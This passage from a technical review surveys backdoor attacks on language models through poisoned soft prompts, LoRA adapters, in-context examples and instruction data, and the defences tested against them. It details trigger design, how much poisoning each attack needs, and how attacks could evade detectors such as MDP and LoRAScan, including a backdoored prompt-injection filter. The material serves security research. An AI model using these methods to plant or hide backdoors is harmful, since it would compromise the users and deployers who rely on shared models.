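The first term is the usual loss on clean examples. The second is the share of triggered examples that don't get the target label, since **1** equals one when the condition in brackets holds and zero otherwise. This share usually stays the same when the numbers in the prompt change slightly, so gradient descent can't reduce it directly. The program presumably used the ordinary loss on the relabelled examples instead, which fits the researchers' description of the step as supervised learning on the combined dataset.

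An attacker can plant a backdoor by changing only the prompt because the model computes the vector at the blank from the entire input. The right values in the soft prompt can make the trigger strongly affect that vector, even though the model's weights give the trigger no special role.

Du and colleagues tested the base versions of BERT, RoBERTa and T5 on eight tasks, adding one poisoned example for every ten clean ones. The table shows T5's results on five of the tasks. Attack success is the percentage of triggered inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the target class.

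| Task | Accuracy, clean prompt | Accuracy, poisoned prompt | Attack success, clean prompt | Attack success, poisoned prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 93.6 | 93.6 | 9.3 | 100 |
| OffensEval (offensive tweets) | 79.8 | 79.8 | 9.5 | 100 |
| Enron (spam) | 98.3 | 99.1 | 3.8 | 100 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 92.5 | 81.4 | 10.1 | 100 |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 76.5 | 70.8 | 23.3 | 100 |

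The success rate was above 99% for every model and task. With BERT and RoBERTa, the poisoned prompt lowered accuracy by at most about one point, although BERT scored only 55% on RTE even with a clean prompt, so its accuracy had little room to fall. T5's accuracy fell 11 points on QNLI and 6 on RTE, which a user who knew its normal scores could notice.

The attack needs a few hundred poisoned examples. Du and colleagues used a version of SST-2 with 60,613 training examples. With about 60 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded 11% to 17% of the time, not far above the rate for a clean prompt. With about 180, it succeeded 99% of the time on T5 and 86% on BERT, but only 21% on RoBERTa. They report good results on all three models with about 300 or more.

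A soft prompt of just one vector can hold a backdoor, with a 99% success rate at the standard amount of poisoning. Du and colleagues also planted five triggers in one prompt, one for each rating on a five-point scale, and all five worked almost every time. T5's accuracy fell from 55% to 42%, although the researchers write that the five triggers did no damage to accuracy.

An attacker may not have the victim's exact data. When Du and colleagues trained a prompt on SST-2 and used it on IMDB, another set of film reviews, the trigger worked 98% of the time on T5, 73% on BERT and 31% on RoBERTa. They also report success rates of 83% to 100% when using the SST-2 prompt on unrelated tasks such as spam detection. These higher figures are less convincing because accuracy was as low as 18%, and a classifier that gave nearly every message the target label would have a high success rate without any backdoor.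 Users would also have no reason to keep a prompt that worked so badly.

### BadPrompt: poisoning with 32 examples

Three hundred poisoned examples are far more than a few-shot training set contains. *BadPrompt* (Cai, Xu and colleagues, 2022) tested four existing backdoor attacks on models trained with 16 examples per class. The two attacks with the highest success rates left clean accuracy at only about 50% on two-class tasks. Under the other two, accuracy kept falling as the number of poisoned examples rose. With 32 training examples, ten false labels affect nearly a third of the data.

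BadPrompt is designed to reduce this damage by choosing triggers that suit the task. The attacker is a company that trains models for customers. A customer uploads a few labelled examples, and the company returns a model with a backdoor. Although Cai and colleagues describe this as an attack on the prompt, the training also changes the weights of the language model. BadPrompt therefore doesn't show that an attacker could plant a backdoor in the few-shot setting by supplying only a small prompt file.

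First, the attacking company looks for words that already indicate the target label. It trains a clean model on the customer's data and draws random combinations of words from the examples with the target label. It feeds each combination to the clean model and keeps those that the model most confidently assigns to the target class, for instance the top 20.

Some of these combinations also resemble examples from other classes. If the target label is "positive", a combination such as "funny film" might come from a favourable review but also sound like part of a complaint. Training the model to answer "positive" whenever it sees these words could cause mistakes on ordinary negative reviews. The attacker therefore compares the model's vector *h*_τ for each candidate τ with the average vector of the examples that don't have the target label:

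γ = cos(*h*_τ, average of *h*ⱼ over those examples)

The attacker keeps the candidates with the lowest cosine similarity.

The second step is meant to choose the best trigger for each input. A candidate *i* has a vector *e*ᵢ and an input *x* has a vector *e*ₓ. The program joins the two end to end, multiplies the result by a learned vector *u* and applies a softmax over all the candidates:

α(*i*, *x*) = exp([*e*ᵢ; *e*ₓ] · *u*) / Σₖ exp([*e*ₖ; *e*ₓ] · *u*)

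Training needs quantities that change gradually, but a trigger on a list is either picked or not. Cai and colleagues therefore use Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise to these probabilities and blends the candidates' vectors in the resulting proportions. The program can then adjust *u* and the model together.

As printed, however, the formula can learn which triggers work best overall but can't match them to particular inputs. If *u* is split into a part *u*₁ that multiplies the trigger and a part *u*₂ that multiplies the input, the score is *e*ᵢ · *u*₁ + *e*ₓ · *u*₂. The second term is the same for every candidate, so it cancels in the softmax, and α doesn't depend on the input. The program that Cai and colleagues ran may differ from the formula.

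They attacked RoBERTa-large on five tasks, using two ways of learning prompts, P-tuning and DART. In four of the tasks, they poisoned 2 to 10 of the 32 training examples. In the fifth, TREC, which sorts questions into six types, they poisoned 6 to 30 of the 96. Their success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs that the model gets wrong once the trigger is added.

With DART, clean accuracy ranged from 85.5% on TREC to 92.0% on SST-2, and the attack's success rate ranged from 89.4% on TREC to 97.3% on SUBJ, which separates opinions from factual statements. P-tuning gave similar results. Cai and colleagues report a success rate above 97% on three of the tasks with only two poisoned examples.

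They also removed parts of the method to see what each contributes. The table averages their DART results over the five tasks.

| Version | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Full BadPrompt | 89.1 | 95.1 |
| Candidates resembling other classes kept | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Top-ranked candidate for every input | 84.3 | 87.1 |
| Random candidate for each input | 85.2 | 80.8 |

Removing candidate triggers that resemble other classes improves both accuracy and attack success. Learning which trigger to use for each input also helps, but this doesn't show that different inputs need different triggers, because learning one better trigger for all inputs could produce the same gain.

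Some of BadPrompt's success may come from the trigger words themselves rather than from poisoning. The triggers are words that push a clean model towards the target label, so adding them to a mildly negative review could change its classification even without poisoning. Measuring the same triggers' success rate on an unpoisoned model would separate the two effects.

### PoisonPrompt: tuning the prompt and the trigger together

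PPT fixes the trigger and trains the prompt to respond to it, whereas *POISONPROMPT* (Yao, Lou and Qin, 2023) trains both. Yao, Lou and Qin consider a market in which specialists sell prompts to companies that run language models. They attack both soft prompts and prompts made of words and, as in PPT, keep the model's weights fixed.

The attacker sets aside 5% of the training examples and adds a placeholder for the trigger to each. The attacker also picks target words, which don't stand for any label but already have a fairly high probability of filling the blank under the model. For a triggered example, either a target word or a correct label word counts as a right answer during training.

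The best trigger depends on the prompt, and the best prompt depends on the trigger. Yao and colleagues write this as one optimisation inside another:

*x*_trigger = argmin *L*_b(*f*, *f*_p\*(*x* + *x*_trigger), 𝒱ₜ)
subject to *f*_p\* = argmin *L*_p(*f*, *f*_p(*x* + *x*_trigger), 𝒱_y)

Here *f* is the fixed model, *f*_p the prompt, 𝒱_y the correct words and 𝒱ₜ the target words. *L*_p is the loss on the ordinary task and *L*_b the loss on the attack, which is low when the model assigns high probability to the target words.

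In practice, the program starts with the second line, keeping the trigger fixed while it tunes the prompt for the task. It then keeps the prompt fixed and searches, much as AutoPrompt does, for a trigger that makes the target words more likely. It repeats both steps in turn.

Yao and colleagues tested BERT-large, RoBERTa-large and Meta's LLaMA-7B on six tasks. They used AutoPrompt with four tokens for the worded prompts, and 10 to 32 vectors for the soft prompts. The table gives LLaMA's accuracy on clean inputs, with attack success in brackets. The soft prompts in the table use P-Tuning v2.

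| Task | Worded prompt | Soft prompt |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 85.3 (100) | 95.4 (100) |
| IMDB | 80.7 (95.2) | 90.2 (100) |
| AG's News | 80.3 (100) | 95.3 (100) |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 79.7 (96.9) | 87.7 (100) |
| QNLI | 60.6 (93.2) | 92.3 (100) |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another, contradict it or neither?) | 46.5 (93.2) | 90.2 (100) |

Poisoning lowered accuracy by less than 10 points in every case, and the drop was smaller for soft prompts than for worded ones. The worded prompts would be hard to sell for the last two tasks, where they score far below the soft prompts. Since the drop from poisoning was under 10 points, most of that gap must come from the way AutoPrompt builds a prompt.

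"Success" here means the model fills the blank with a target word. A classifier that compares only the probabilities of its label words, like most in earlier sections, would ignore the target words, so the result doesn't show that the attacker can choose the label. The result is more relevant to an application that uses whatever word the model produces. Yao and colleagues don't report how often the same triggers succeed with a clean prompt. They searched for triggers that make already likely words more likely, so some might work without a backdoor, as AToP's triggers do.

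### Control of the prompt and of the input

All three attacks require the attacker to control both the prompt's training and the input text. A poisoned prompt behaves like an ordinary one until the trigger appears, and the trigger has little effect on most tasks if the prompt is clean. With a clean prompt in PPT, the trigger produced the target label for at most 11% of inputs on the six main single-text classification tasks, and for up to 16% on average on the five-point scale.

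The attacker doesn't need access to the deployer's system, though. Someone who publishes a poisoned prompt for spam filtering can put the trigger in their own emails, and so can anyone they tell about it. This wouldn't work for a classifier that reads only a company's internal documents unless the attacker could get text into one of them.

An attacker using PPT or PoisonPrompt needs to control a small file, while one using BadPrompt needs to control the whole training process. The BadPrompt attacker also gets the customer's examples, whereas someone who publishes a prompt has to guess what data strangers will use with it.

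### From soft prompts to low-rank adapters

Soft prompts never became the usual way to share a customised model. Most people now use LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which also keeps the original weights fixed but adds a correction to them. For a weight matrix *W*, the model uses

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

where training changes only *B* and *A*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, so together they hold about 131,000, less than 1% as many. The file that contains *B* and *A* for each adapted matrix is called a LoRA adapter.

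*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls LoRA the standard method and rates soft prompts as niche because they are weaker on complex tasks. Hugging Face's *Beyond LoRA* examined 20,834 model descriptions on the company's site that named exactly one method of this kind. LoRA was named in 20,509 of them (98.4%), and soft prompts and all other alternatives made up the remaining 325.

Software support has also moved away from soft prompts. Version 0.9.0 of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, could load soft-prompt files from Hugging Face. vLLM has since deprecated the feature, while LoRA still works, according to *Feature Support*, a page for vLLM Ascend, the version that runs on Huawei's chips. IBM announced in *What's new for watsonx as a Service* (2025) that it was deprecating soft-prompt training on its AI platform and would soon withdraw it. Hugging Face's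 *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* still explains how to use soft prompts through a separate library, but an attacker who wanted to reach many victims in 2026 would publish a LoRA adapter instead.

### Backdoors in adapters

A LoRA adapter requires the same trust as a soft prompt. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) describes a user who has the adapter's weights and can run any test on it, but can't check who made it or what data they used. The base model is public, and the user can verify that nobody has altered it.

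Lelle's example is a security tool, an adapter that makes Qwen 2.5 1.5B label text as harmless or as a prompt injection. A prompt injection is text that tries to give a model unauthorised instructions. The clean training set had 546 examples. Lelle copied some of its injections, put a reference to a technical standard in front of each copy and labelled the copies harmless.

With zero or ten poisoned examples, 1.7% of injections carrying the trigger passed as harmless. With 25, all of them did, and accuracy on clean text was 95.7%, the same as without poisoning. Averaged over three runs, the attack's success rate was 31% with 15 poisoned examples, 73% with 20 and 94% with 24. The attack needed fewer poisoned examples on the larger Qwen 2.5 7B, reaching 58% with five and close to 100% with 15.

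The backdoor's success also depended on the size of the adapter. With 25 poisoned examples, an adapter of rank 8 let through 53% of triggered injections on average, while ranks 16 and 32 let through all of them. Accuracy on clean text was about the same at every rank, so the smaller adapter had less capacity to learn the backdoor but enough to learn the task. These are small experiments by a single researcher, with 60 injections in the test set, but they include the unpoisoned comparison that PoisonPrompt lacks.

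Like ProAttack's prompts, Lelle's trigger worked in forms that the training data didn't contain. References to the same series of standards triggered the adapter's backdoor 96% of the time on average, but references to other standards did so only 17% of the time. On Llama 3.2 1B, a poisoned adapter responded to almost any text that began with "per", the first word of the trigger. A deployer who used a prompt similar to ProAttack's trigger would soon notice the backdoor. But a security filter that accepts any text beginning with "per" is harder to catch, because most such text is harmless, so accepting it is usually correct.

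*LoRA-Patch* (2026), a study of defences, includes backdoored adapters with more complicated triggers. Some respond to a plausible phrase, and others respond only when three triggers appear together. Adapters for image models can also contain backdoors. *When LoRA Betrays* (2026) describes one that offers an attractive image style but produces the attacker's chosen content when the trigger appears. Popular adapters on sharing sites such as Civitai can have hundreds of thousands of downloads, and these sites generally don't check adapters for backdoors.

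An attacker can add a backdoor to a useful adapter that someone else has trained and published. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025) presents a way to do this without the adapter's original training data. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes LoRATK, in which an attacker trains one backdoored adapter and merges it with many useful ones from the community, with no further training. A user could therefore download an adapter that performs its task well and comes from an honest author, but that someone else has altered and uploaded again.

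## Defences tested on poisoned classifiers

A deployer who downloads a poisoned model, dataset or adapter doesn't know what the trigger is. A defence therefore has to rely on a property that triggers tend to share, such as looking out of place in a sentence, and it fails when the attacker's trigger lacks that property.

### Removing words that don't fit

ONION, which Qi, Chen and colleagues proposed in 2021, looks for words that make a text harder to predict. A language model first measures the perplexity *p*₀ of the whole input. The program then deletes each word *i* in turn, measures the new perplexity *p*ᵢ and gives the word a score:

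*f*ᵢ = *p*₀ − *p*ᵢ

ONION scores each word by how much the text's perplexity falls when the word is deleted, and removes every word whose score exceeds a threshold. If a film review has a perplexity of 400 with the rare token "mn" in it and 120 without, the token scores 280. Deleting an ordinary word usually makes the review less fluent, so that word scores near or below zero. Xu and colleagues proposed a similar filter for out-of-place words to defend against their own triggers, BToP and AToP.

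How well ONION works depends on the trigger. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (Luong and Chen, 2026) tested it on backdoored BERT models. On film reviews (SST-2), it cut the attack success rate from 99.7% to 20.7% when the trigger was "mn", but only from 100% to 93.5% when the trigger was the sentence "I watched this 3D movie". Each word of that sentence fits the words around it, so deleting any one doesn't make the text much easier to predict.

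ProAttack's trigger is also a fluent sentence that a reader expects in front of the input. *Prompt as Triggers for Backdoor Attack* reports tests of ONION and of SCPD, a defence that rewrites the input. The table gives the accuracy of the poisoned BERT-base on clean inputs, with attack success in brackets.

| Task | No defence | ONION | SCPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 91.68 (100) | 89.23 (75.00) | 75.45 (41.23) |
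| OLID (offensive tweets) | 84.49 (100) | 84.26 (97.48) | 74.01 (98.91) |
| AG's News (four topics) | 93.55 (99.54) | 93.34 (97.20) | 78.39 (38.80) |

ONION barely affected accuracy but left most of the backdoor's effect in place. Even if it deletes a word or two of the prompt, the rest can still work as a trigger, as Xie and colleagues' tests of similar prompts showed.

ONION did much better in one case, cutting the attack's success rate on news topics to 54.78% with BERT-large. It uses only the text, so it probably made much the same deletions for both sizes of BERT. The difference would then come from how the two poisoned models responded to a damaged prompt, which a deployer can't predict.

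The deployer also has to decide where to put the filter. Filtering the user's text before the application adds the template misses ProAttack's trigger, but filtering the complete input may delete words from the deployer's own instructions.

### Rewriting the input

SCPD rewrites every input in one fixed sentence structure, which should preserve the meaning while changing the exact wording. It relies on the trigger losing its effect when its form changes. An earlier attack used the same kind of rewriting to create triggers, and Zhao and colleagues give an example from it in which "and it's a lousy one at that" becomes "when it comes, it's a bad thing". The new sentence is still negative, but it is vaguer and rather odd.

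This loss of detail lowered accuracy by 16 points on film reviews, 15 on news topics and 10 on tweets. The lower accuracy also makes the attack success rates harder to interpret. With SCPD, the classifier gets about a quarter of clean film reviews wrong. If those errors fall evenly on both classes, about 25% of negative reviews would be classified as positive without any trigger, and the backdoor would account for only about 16 of the remaining 41 points of attack success. On tweets, SCPD lowered accuracy but hardly affected the backdoor.

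Back-translation translates the text into another language and back. In Luong and Chen's tests on BERT and film reviews, it reduced the success rate of the trigger "mn" to 22.0% but left that of the film sentence at 93.5%. Translation can drop a meaningless token but should preserve a meaningful sentence.

All these methods also alter the text that the classifier has to judge. This lowers accuracy most on CoLA, where the task is to decide whether a sentence is grammatical. Deleting a word can make a grammatical sentence ungrammatical, and rewriting can correct the mistake the classifier should find. BERT's accuracy on CoLA was 79.9% without a defence against "mn", 70.5% with back-translation, 66.5% with SCPD and 64.2% with ONION.

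The later journal version of the ProAttack study also tested back-translation and fine-pruning, a defence that removes parts of the network. According to Help Net Security, none of the four defences stopped the attack consistently across all datasets. NTU reports that 97% to 100% of the manipulated inputs got past the earlier defences in one scenario, and 21% to 85% in another.

### Masking words and watching the prediction

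A trigger has to outweigh the rest of the text, so masking it should sharply change the classifier's prediction. *Defending Pre-trained Language Models as Few-shot Learners against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) uses this property in a defence called masking-differential prompting (MDP). It is meant for deployers who have only about 16 examples per class and suspect that their pretrained model contains a backdoor.

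The deployer first wraps each of these examples in the template and records the probabilities that the model gives to every word in its vocabulary for the blank. These records, called anchors, show what predictions on clean text look like. When a new input arrives, the program obtains its probabilities *k* in the same way and measures how far they are from each anchor *a*, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

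*D*(*k* ‖ *a*) = Σ *k*ᵥ log(*k*ᵥ / *a*ᵥ), summed over all words *v* in the vocabulary

The program then masks part of the input at random, measures the distances again, and compares how the anchors rank by distance before and after masking. It repeats this with different masks and measures how much the comparison varies. A clean review should give similar results whichever word is masked. In a review containing the trigger, most masks change little, but masking the trigger changes the prediction sharply. The program rejects the input if the variation exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set to reject about 5% of the clean training examples. They can also tune a soft prompt to make predictions on clean text steadier under masking, which makes the sharp changes easier to detect.

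MDP was tested on RoBERTa-large against five attacks, using five sentence-classification tasks. The table shows the percentage of triggered inputs that each defence let through, averaged over the tasks. The last column gives MDP's results with a template made of ordinary words instead of a soft prompt.

| Attack | Trigger | ONION | MDP, soft prompt | MDP, worded template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Rare word | 21 | 5 | 14 |
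| AddSent | Neutral sentence | 31 | 7 | 31 |
| LWP | Combination of words | 17 | 5 | 21 |
| EP | Word with an altered embedding | 9 | 6 | 21 |
| SOS | Several words together in a natural sentence | 55 | 2 | 23 (four tasks) |

With a soft prompt, MDP let through about 5% of triggered inputs overall, compared with 27% for ONION. The researchers write that MDP had the lowest rate for every attack and task, but ONION did better in three of the 25 cases. With a worded template, MDP lost most of its lead. ONION examines only the text, so its results shouldn't depend on the kind of prompt. On that basis, it appears to match or beat MDP against every attack except BadNets and SOS. The researchers suggest that a soft prompt gives training more freedom to steady the predictions on clean text.

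When the researchers left out the anchors and measured only how much the model's confidence in its answer varied under masking, the share of triggered inputs that got through rose to between 10% and 83%.

They also work out when an attacker could escape detection, using a simplified case with one anchor, one trigger token and one masked token at a time. Take a text of *n* tokens. In *n* − 1 of the masked versions the trigger is still there, and the model gives the target label a probability of at least κ⁺. In the remaining version it gives at most κ⁻. Let *h*(*p*) be the divergence from the anchor for a prediction *p*. If the probabilities take exactly these two values, then *n* − 1 of the distances equal *h*(κ⁺) and one equals *h*(κ⁻), so their standard deviation is |*h*(κ⁺) − *h*(κ⁻)| × √(*n* − 1)/*n*. To stay below the threshold γ, the attacker needs

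|*h*(κ⁺) − *h*(κ⁻)| ≤ γ × *n*/√(*n* − 1)

The researchers call this a dilemma because a stronger backdoor widens the gap on the left and makes detection easier. But the limit on the right rises with text length, because a random mask rarely hits the trigger in a long text. The factor *n*/√(*n* − 1) is 2.5 for five tokens and about 10 for 101. The test sets averaged only 10 to 24 words per text, so the results may not hold for emails or articles.

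MDP would also have trouble with ProAttack, although the researchers did not test this combination. MDP masks words in the input but not in the template, where ProAttack puts its trigger. Masking the template as well might not help much, since the backdoor still works when a word of the prompt is missing. The researchers also leave attacks such as BToP and BadPrompt for later work.

Any defence that rejects inputs will also reject some clean ones. In these tests, MDP rejected about 4.6% of clean inputs. If one input in 1,000 contained a trigger, MDP would catch about 95 of the 100 attacks in 100,000 inputs and reject about 4,600 clean inputs, so 98% of its rejections would be false alarms.

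### Restricting what fine-tuning can change

The journal version of the ProAttack paper proposes to stop the model from learning the backdoor by fine-tuning on the poisoned data with LoRA, which trains only a small correction to the original weights.

Help Net Security reports that LoRA cut ProAttack's success substantially on several datasets and largely preserved accuracy. LoRA also worked against two other clean-label attacks, BadNet, which uses a rare word as its trigger, and InSent, which uses a fixed sentence. When the researchers raised the rank, attack success rose again. Shuai Zhao said that the right rank depends on the task and that LoRA's role as a general-purpose defence "remains limited in practice". A deployer can't easily tell whether the chosen rank is low enough, because testing it would require inputs that contain the trigger. Clean accuracy doesn't help either, because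 in Lelle's experiments the rank affected the backdoor's success but hardly changed clean accuracy.

The researchers argue that a model has to update all its parameters to link a trigger to a label, which LoRA prevents. This is not true of all attacks. PPT planted a backdoor by training a single vector of 768 numbers, and Lelle planted one with LoRA itself. But both used false labels, which force even a model with few trainable parameters to learn the trigger. A clean-label attack keeps the correct labels, so such a model may learn only the task. This would explain why LoRA helps against ProAttack, and it suggests that LoRA gives much less protection when the attacker can change labels. The researchers say that its performance against such attacks needs further study.

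### When the weights are already poisoned

Luong and Chen seem to have found the opposite, that LoRA left backdoors almost intact. They used the same two kinds of trigger, a rare word and a fixed sentence, and their poisoned examples were also correctly labelled. But they planted the backdoors by fully fine-tuning BERT, RoBERTa and LLaMA on 1,500 poisoned examples from a related dataset. They then fine-tuned the models on clean data for the final task, either by changing all the weights or with LoRA. The table shows the attack success rate afterwards, averaged over the three models and two triggers.

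| Task | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 36 | 98 |
| CR (product reviews) | 55 | 96 |
| CoLA (grammar) | 100 | 100 |

The rate for LoRA was at least 84% in every case. Full fine-tuning removed much of the backdoor's effect on film reviews, with rates as low as 9%, but did not help on the grammar task.

The two findings are compatible because LoRA makes only a limited change to the model. A limited change can keep the backdoor out when clean weights are trained on poisoned data, but it leaves the backdoor in when poisoned weights are trained on clean data. The second case applies to a deployer who fine-tunes a model from a supplier like those in BToP and NOTABLE. *Acquiring Clean Language Models from Backdoor Poisoned Datasets by Downscaling Frequency Space* (2024), which proposes another defence based on low-rank adaptation, draws the same distinction. It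 covers training on poisoned data and leaves poisoned models for later work, whether the new data is clean or poisoned.

Luong and Chen argue that the rank is not the main reason why LoRA fails to erase a backdoor. They analyse a simplified linear classifier with poisoned weights *W*, to which LoRA adds a correction Δ*W* multiplied by a scaling factor *s*. On a triggered input, *W* favours the attacker's label and Δ*W* has to outweigh it. The correct label wins if

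*s* > *ρ*_bd / (*ρ*_cl − *ρ*_tr) × *σ*_W / *σ*_Δ

*σ*_W and *σ*_Δ are the largest singular values of the two matrices, or the most each can amplify an input. *ρ*_bd is the strength of the backdoor relative to *σ*_W, *ρ*_cl is how well the correction supports the correct label, and *ρ*_tr is how much the trigger interferes with that support. With the invented values *σ*_W = 20, *σ*_Δ = 0.5, *ρ*_bd = 0.5 and a difference in brackets of 0.25, *s* would have to exceed 80. As printed, the proof assumes only that the backdoor is at least as strong as *ρ*_bd, but the guarantee also requires it to be no stronger, so *ρ*_bd has to be the actual strength.

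In the models measured, the correction's largest singular value was far below that of the original weights. Multiplying the correction by a large enough factor after training removed the backdoor on LLaMA, but a factor of 128 also reduced accuracy on clean text.

Their own method, RoRA, makes the correction stronger and better directed. During training, it randomly drops part of the original weights' contribution so that the correction has to learn more of the task. It also penalises corrections that point in the same directions as the original weights. After training, it scales the correction up to match those weights. On film reviews, RoRA reduced attack success to between 2% and 17%. It was less reliable on the grammar task, where the sentence trigger still succeeded 60% of the time on BERT and 75% on RoBERTa.

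A deployer who trusts neither the weights nor the data therefore faces a difficult choice. A correction strong enough to erase a backdoor from the weights can probably also learn a new one from the data, much as raising LoRA's rank made ProAttack effective again.

### Checking adapters

An adapter's base model usually comes from a known source, so any backdoor should be in the adapter. The deployer can look for one by comparing the model's behaviour with and without the adapter. Testing likely triggers is not enough, because the deployer would have to guess details such as which series of standards activates the backdoor in Lelle's adapter.

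Obidov and Guo (2026), in *LoRAScan*, look for triggered inputs by monitoring the adapter's internal activity. In each of the adapter's pairs of matrices, *A* compresses the model's vector at each token into a few numbers. LoRAScan measures how large these numbers are and compares the largest value over the whole prompt, *M*, with the average, *ā*:

*s* = *M* × log(1 + *M*/*ā*)

This score is high when the adapter reacts strongly to a few tokens and weakly to the rest. If the maximum is 3 and the average is 1, the score is 4.2. If a trigger raises the maximum to 5 and the average to 1.25, the score is 8.0. Before deployment, the program runs 40 ordinary prompts and selects the 5% of matrix pairs whose scores vary least. It then rejects any prompt whose average score across those pairs is far above normal.

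Obidov and Guo tested 75 backdoored adapters for five chat models, including versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. The backdoors made a model comply with harmful requests, refuse harmless ones or add negative remarks. LoRAScan rejected 98.5% of triggered prompts and accepted 96.6% of clean ones, while ONION rejected 72.1% and accepted 94.4%. LoRAScan's detection rate depended heavily on monitoring the steadiest places. It caught 81% of triggered prompts when it monitored every place, and only 55% when it monitored a random 5%.

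LoRAScan rejected 3.4% of clean prompts, although its threshold should reject only about 0.1% if their scores follow a normal distribution. All 75 adapters came from an existing benchmark, so nobody had built them to evade this detector. Obidov and Guo acknowledge that an attacker could add a penalty during training to smooth out the spikes.

*LoRA-Patch* tries to make a suspicious adapter safe to use instead of rejecting inputs. It calculates a refusal direction, the difference between a model's average internal vectors for harmful and harmless requests, both with and without the adapter. On Llama 3.1, five backdoored adapters shifted this direction much more than a clean one did. The defence adds vectors to the model's last eight layers at run time to push the model back towards the original direction. On three models, average attack success fell from 74–78% to 39–50%, while accuracy on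 maths problems fell by about two points.

All the backdoors in that test made the model answer harmful requests, so a change in the refusal direction is expected. A backdoor that makes a classifier label a negative review as positive may not affect refusals, and this method would then have nothing to correct.

Studies report different results for plain fine-tuning on clean data. In *LoRA-Patch*'s tests it barely helped, and attack success stayed above 72% on average. In Obidov and Guo's tests it reduced the unwanted behaviour on triggered prompts from 97% to 9%. But on Llama 3, part of this improvement was misleading, because the model had become much more willing to answer harmful requests that lacked the trigger. Before fine-tuning, it complied with 86% of harmful requests with the trigger and 3% without it. Afterwards, it complied with 52% in both cases.

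## Instructions that switch a language model's behaviour

ProAttack trains a classifier to give one fixed answer whenever a certain ordinary question surrounds the input. A general language model follows instructions for many tasks and writes free text, so a similar trigger could control much more than a label. Attackers can link a behaviour to a particular wording by manipulating the solved examples in a prompt or the data used to train the model to follow instructions. Developers can use the same technique, for example to confine an unwanted behaviour to a prompt that they use only during training.

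### Poisoned examples in the prompt

A language model can pick up a task from a few solved examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. The model reads an instruction *I*, *k* examples and then the new text *x*:

{*I*, *s*(*x*₁, *l*(*y*₁)), …, *s*(*x*ₖ, *l*(*y*ₖ)), *x*}

Here *l* is the wording that introduces each label *y*, such as "It was positive", and *s* joins that wording to the text. The program then picks the label to which the model assigns the highest probability.

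ProAttack's first author, Shuai Zhao, also led a study of this setting, *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2024). It presents ICLAttack, which poisons the examples and involves no training. In the version closest to ProAttack, the attacker changes the words before the label from "It was" to "This sentence was" for some of the negative film reviews. If "This sentence was" also follows the new review, the model tends to answer "negative". In the other version, the attacker adds the sentence "I watched this 3D movie." to the end of some negative reviews and the new one. All the examples keep their correct labels in both versions.

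For film reviews, the prompts held about 12 examples, and the attacker altered four to six of them. If half of the 12 reviews are negative, the attacker altered most or all of the negative ones. As in ProAttack, the altered wording appears with only one label.

The table shows results on film reviews (SST-2) in per cent. Attack success is the share of positive reviews that the model labels negative when the trigger is present.

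| Model | Accuracy, clean examples | Accuracy, altered wording | Success, altered wording | Success, added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B | 88.9 | 87.5 | 94.6 | 98.7 |
| OPT 13B | 92.0 | 90.2 | 100 | 93.2 |
| OPT 30B | 94.5 | 92.9 | 89.8 | 85.2 |
| OPT 66B | 92.9 | 94.3 | 81.9 | 98.2 |
| Falcon 180B | 93.0 | 95.1 | 80.8 | 86.6 |

The success rate was only 1.0% to 2.6% on three of the OPT models when the examples were clean and only the new review carried a trigger, so nearly all of the effect comes from the examples. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the attack works equally well on large models. But the altered wording was somewhat less effective on the three largest models in this table, though it still worked at least 80% of the time.

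On five OPT models, the added sentence had a success rate of 85% to 100% at the end of the review, but 10% to 36% at the beginning and 9% to 35% at a random position. These models read from left to right, and a sentence at the end comes just before the label. The models may therefore be continuing a recent pattern ("after these words comes *negative*") without having learned any general rule about the sentence. The altered wording always comes just before the label, which would help explain why it works.

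None of the five defences tested greatly reduced the altered wording's success rate. Across the same five models, it averaged 96% without a defence and 83% with back-translation, the most effective defence. ONION, which deletes words that don't fit, raised it slightly.

The attacker in this study builds the prompt, while users can only submit texts. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a spam filter that another company runs. An attacker with this control could order the model to give wrong answers, but anyone who read the prompt would see the order. ICLAttack hides the attack in correct examples and a small difference in phrasing. The attacker still has to choose which inputs get the altered wording, as in ProAttack. Replacing the examples removes the backdoor, because the attack doesn't change the model.

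Zhao and colleagues also report a 92.7% success rate on GPT-4 in a summarization test. But they changed the labels and added biased instructions in that test, so the result doesn't show how well the attack works with correctly labelled examples.

### Poisoned instructions in the training data

A backdoor in the weights lasts longer. In instruction tuning, developers teach a model to follow instructions by fine-tuning it on many tasks. Each example contains an instruction, an input and an answer, and the instructions often come from volunteers or paid contributors. In *Instructions as Backdoors*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023) asked what a contributor could achieve by changing only the instructions. They are a different team from the one behind BToP.

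The attacker picks training examples that already have the target label and replaces their instruction without changing the text or label. To find a good replacement, Xu, Ma and colleagues gave ChatGPT six examples with the labels reversed and asked for the instruction most likely to have produced them. The clean instructions came from PromptSource.

The experiments used FLAN-T5, an instruction-tuned model from Google, trained on four tasks: film reviews, hate speech, emotions in tweets and types of question. One set of tests put the film sentence from ICLAttack in three different places, which shows how much its location matters. The figures are averages over the four tasks.

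| What the attacker changes | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|
| Adds the film sentence to the input text | 21 |
| Adds the film sentence to the instruction | 36 |
| Replaces the instruction with the film sentence | 66 |
| Replaces the instruction with a remark about applying for a PhD | 80 |
| Replaces the instruction with the one from ChatGPT | 95 |

Accuracy on clean inputs stayed within one percentage point of the unpoisoned model's. Xu and colleagues suggest that instruction-tuned models give more weight to instructions than to the texts that follow. Replacing the whole instruction also removes the original description of the task, which makes the poisoned examples easier to tell from the others.

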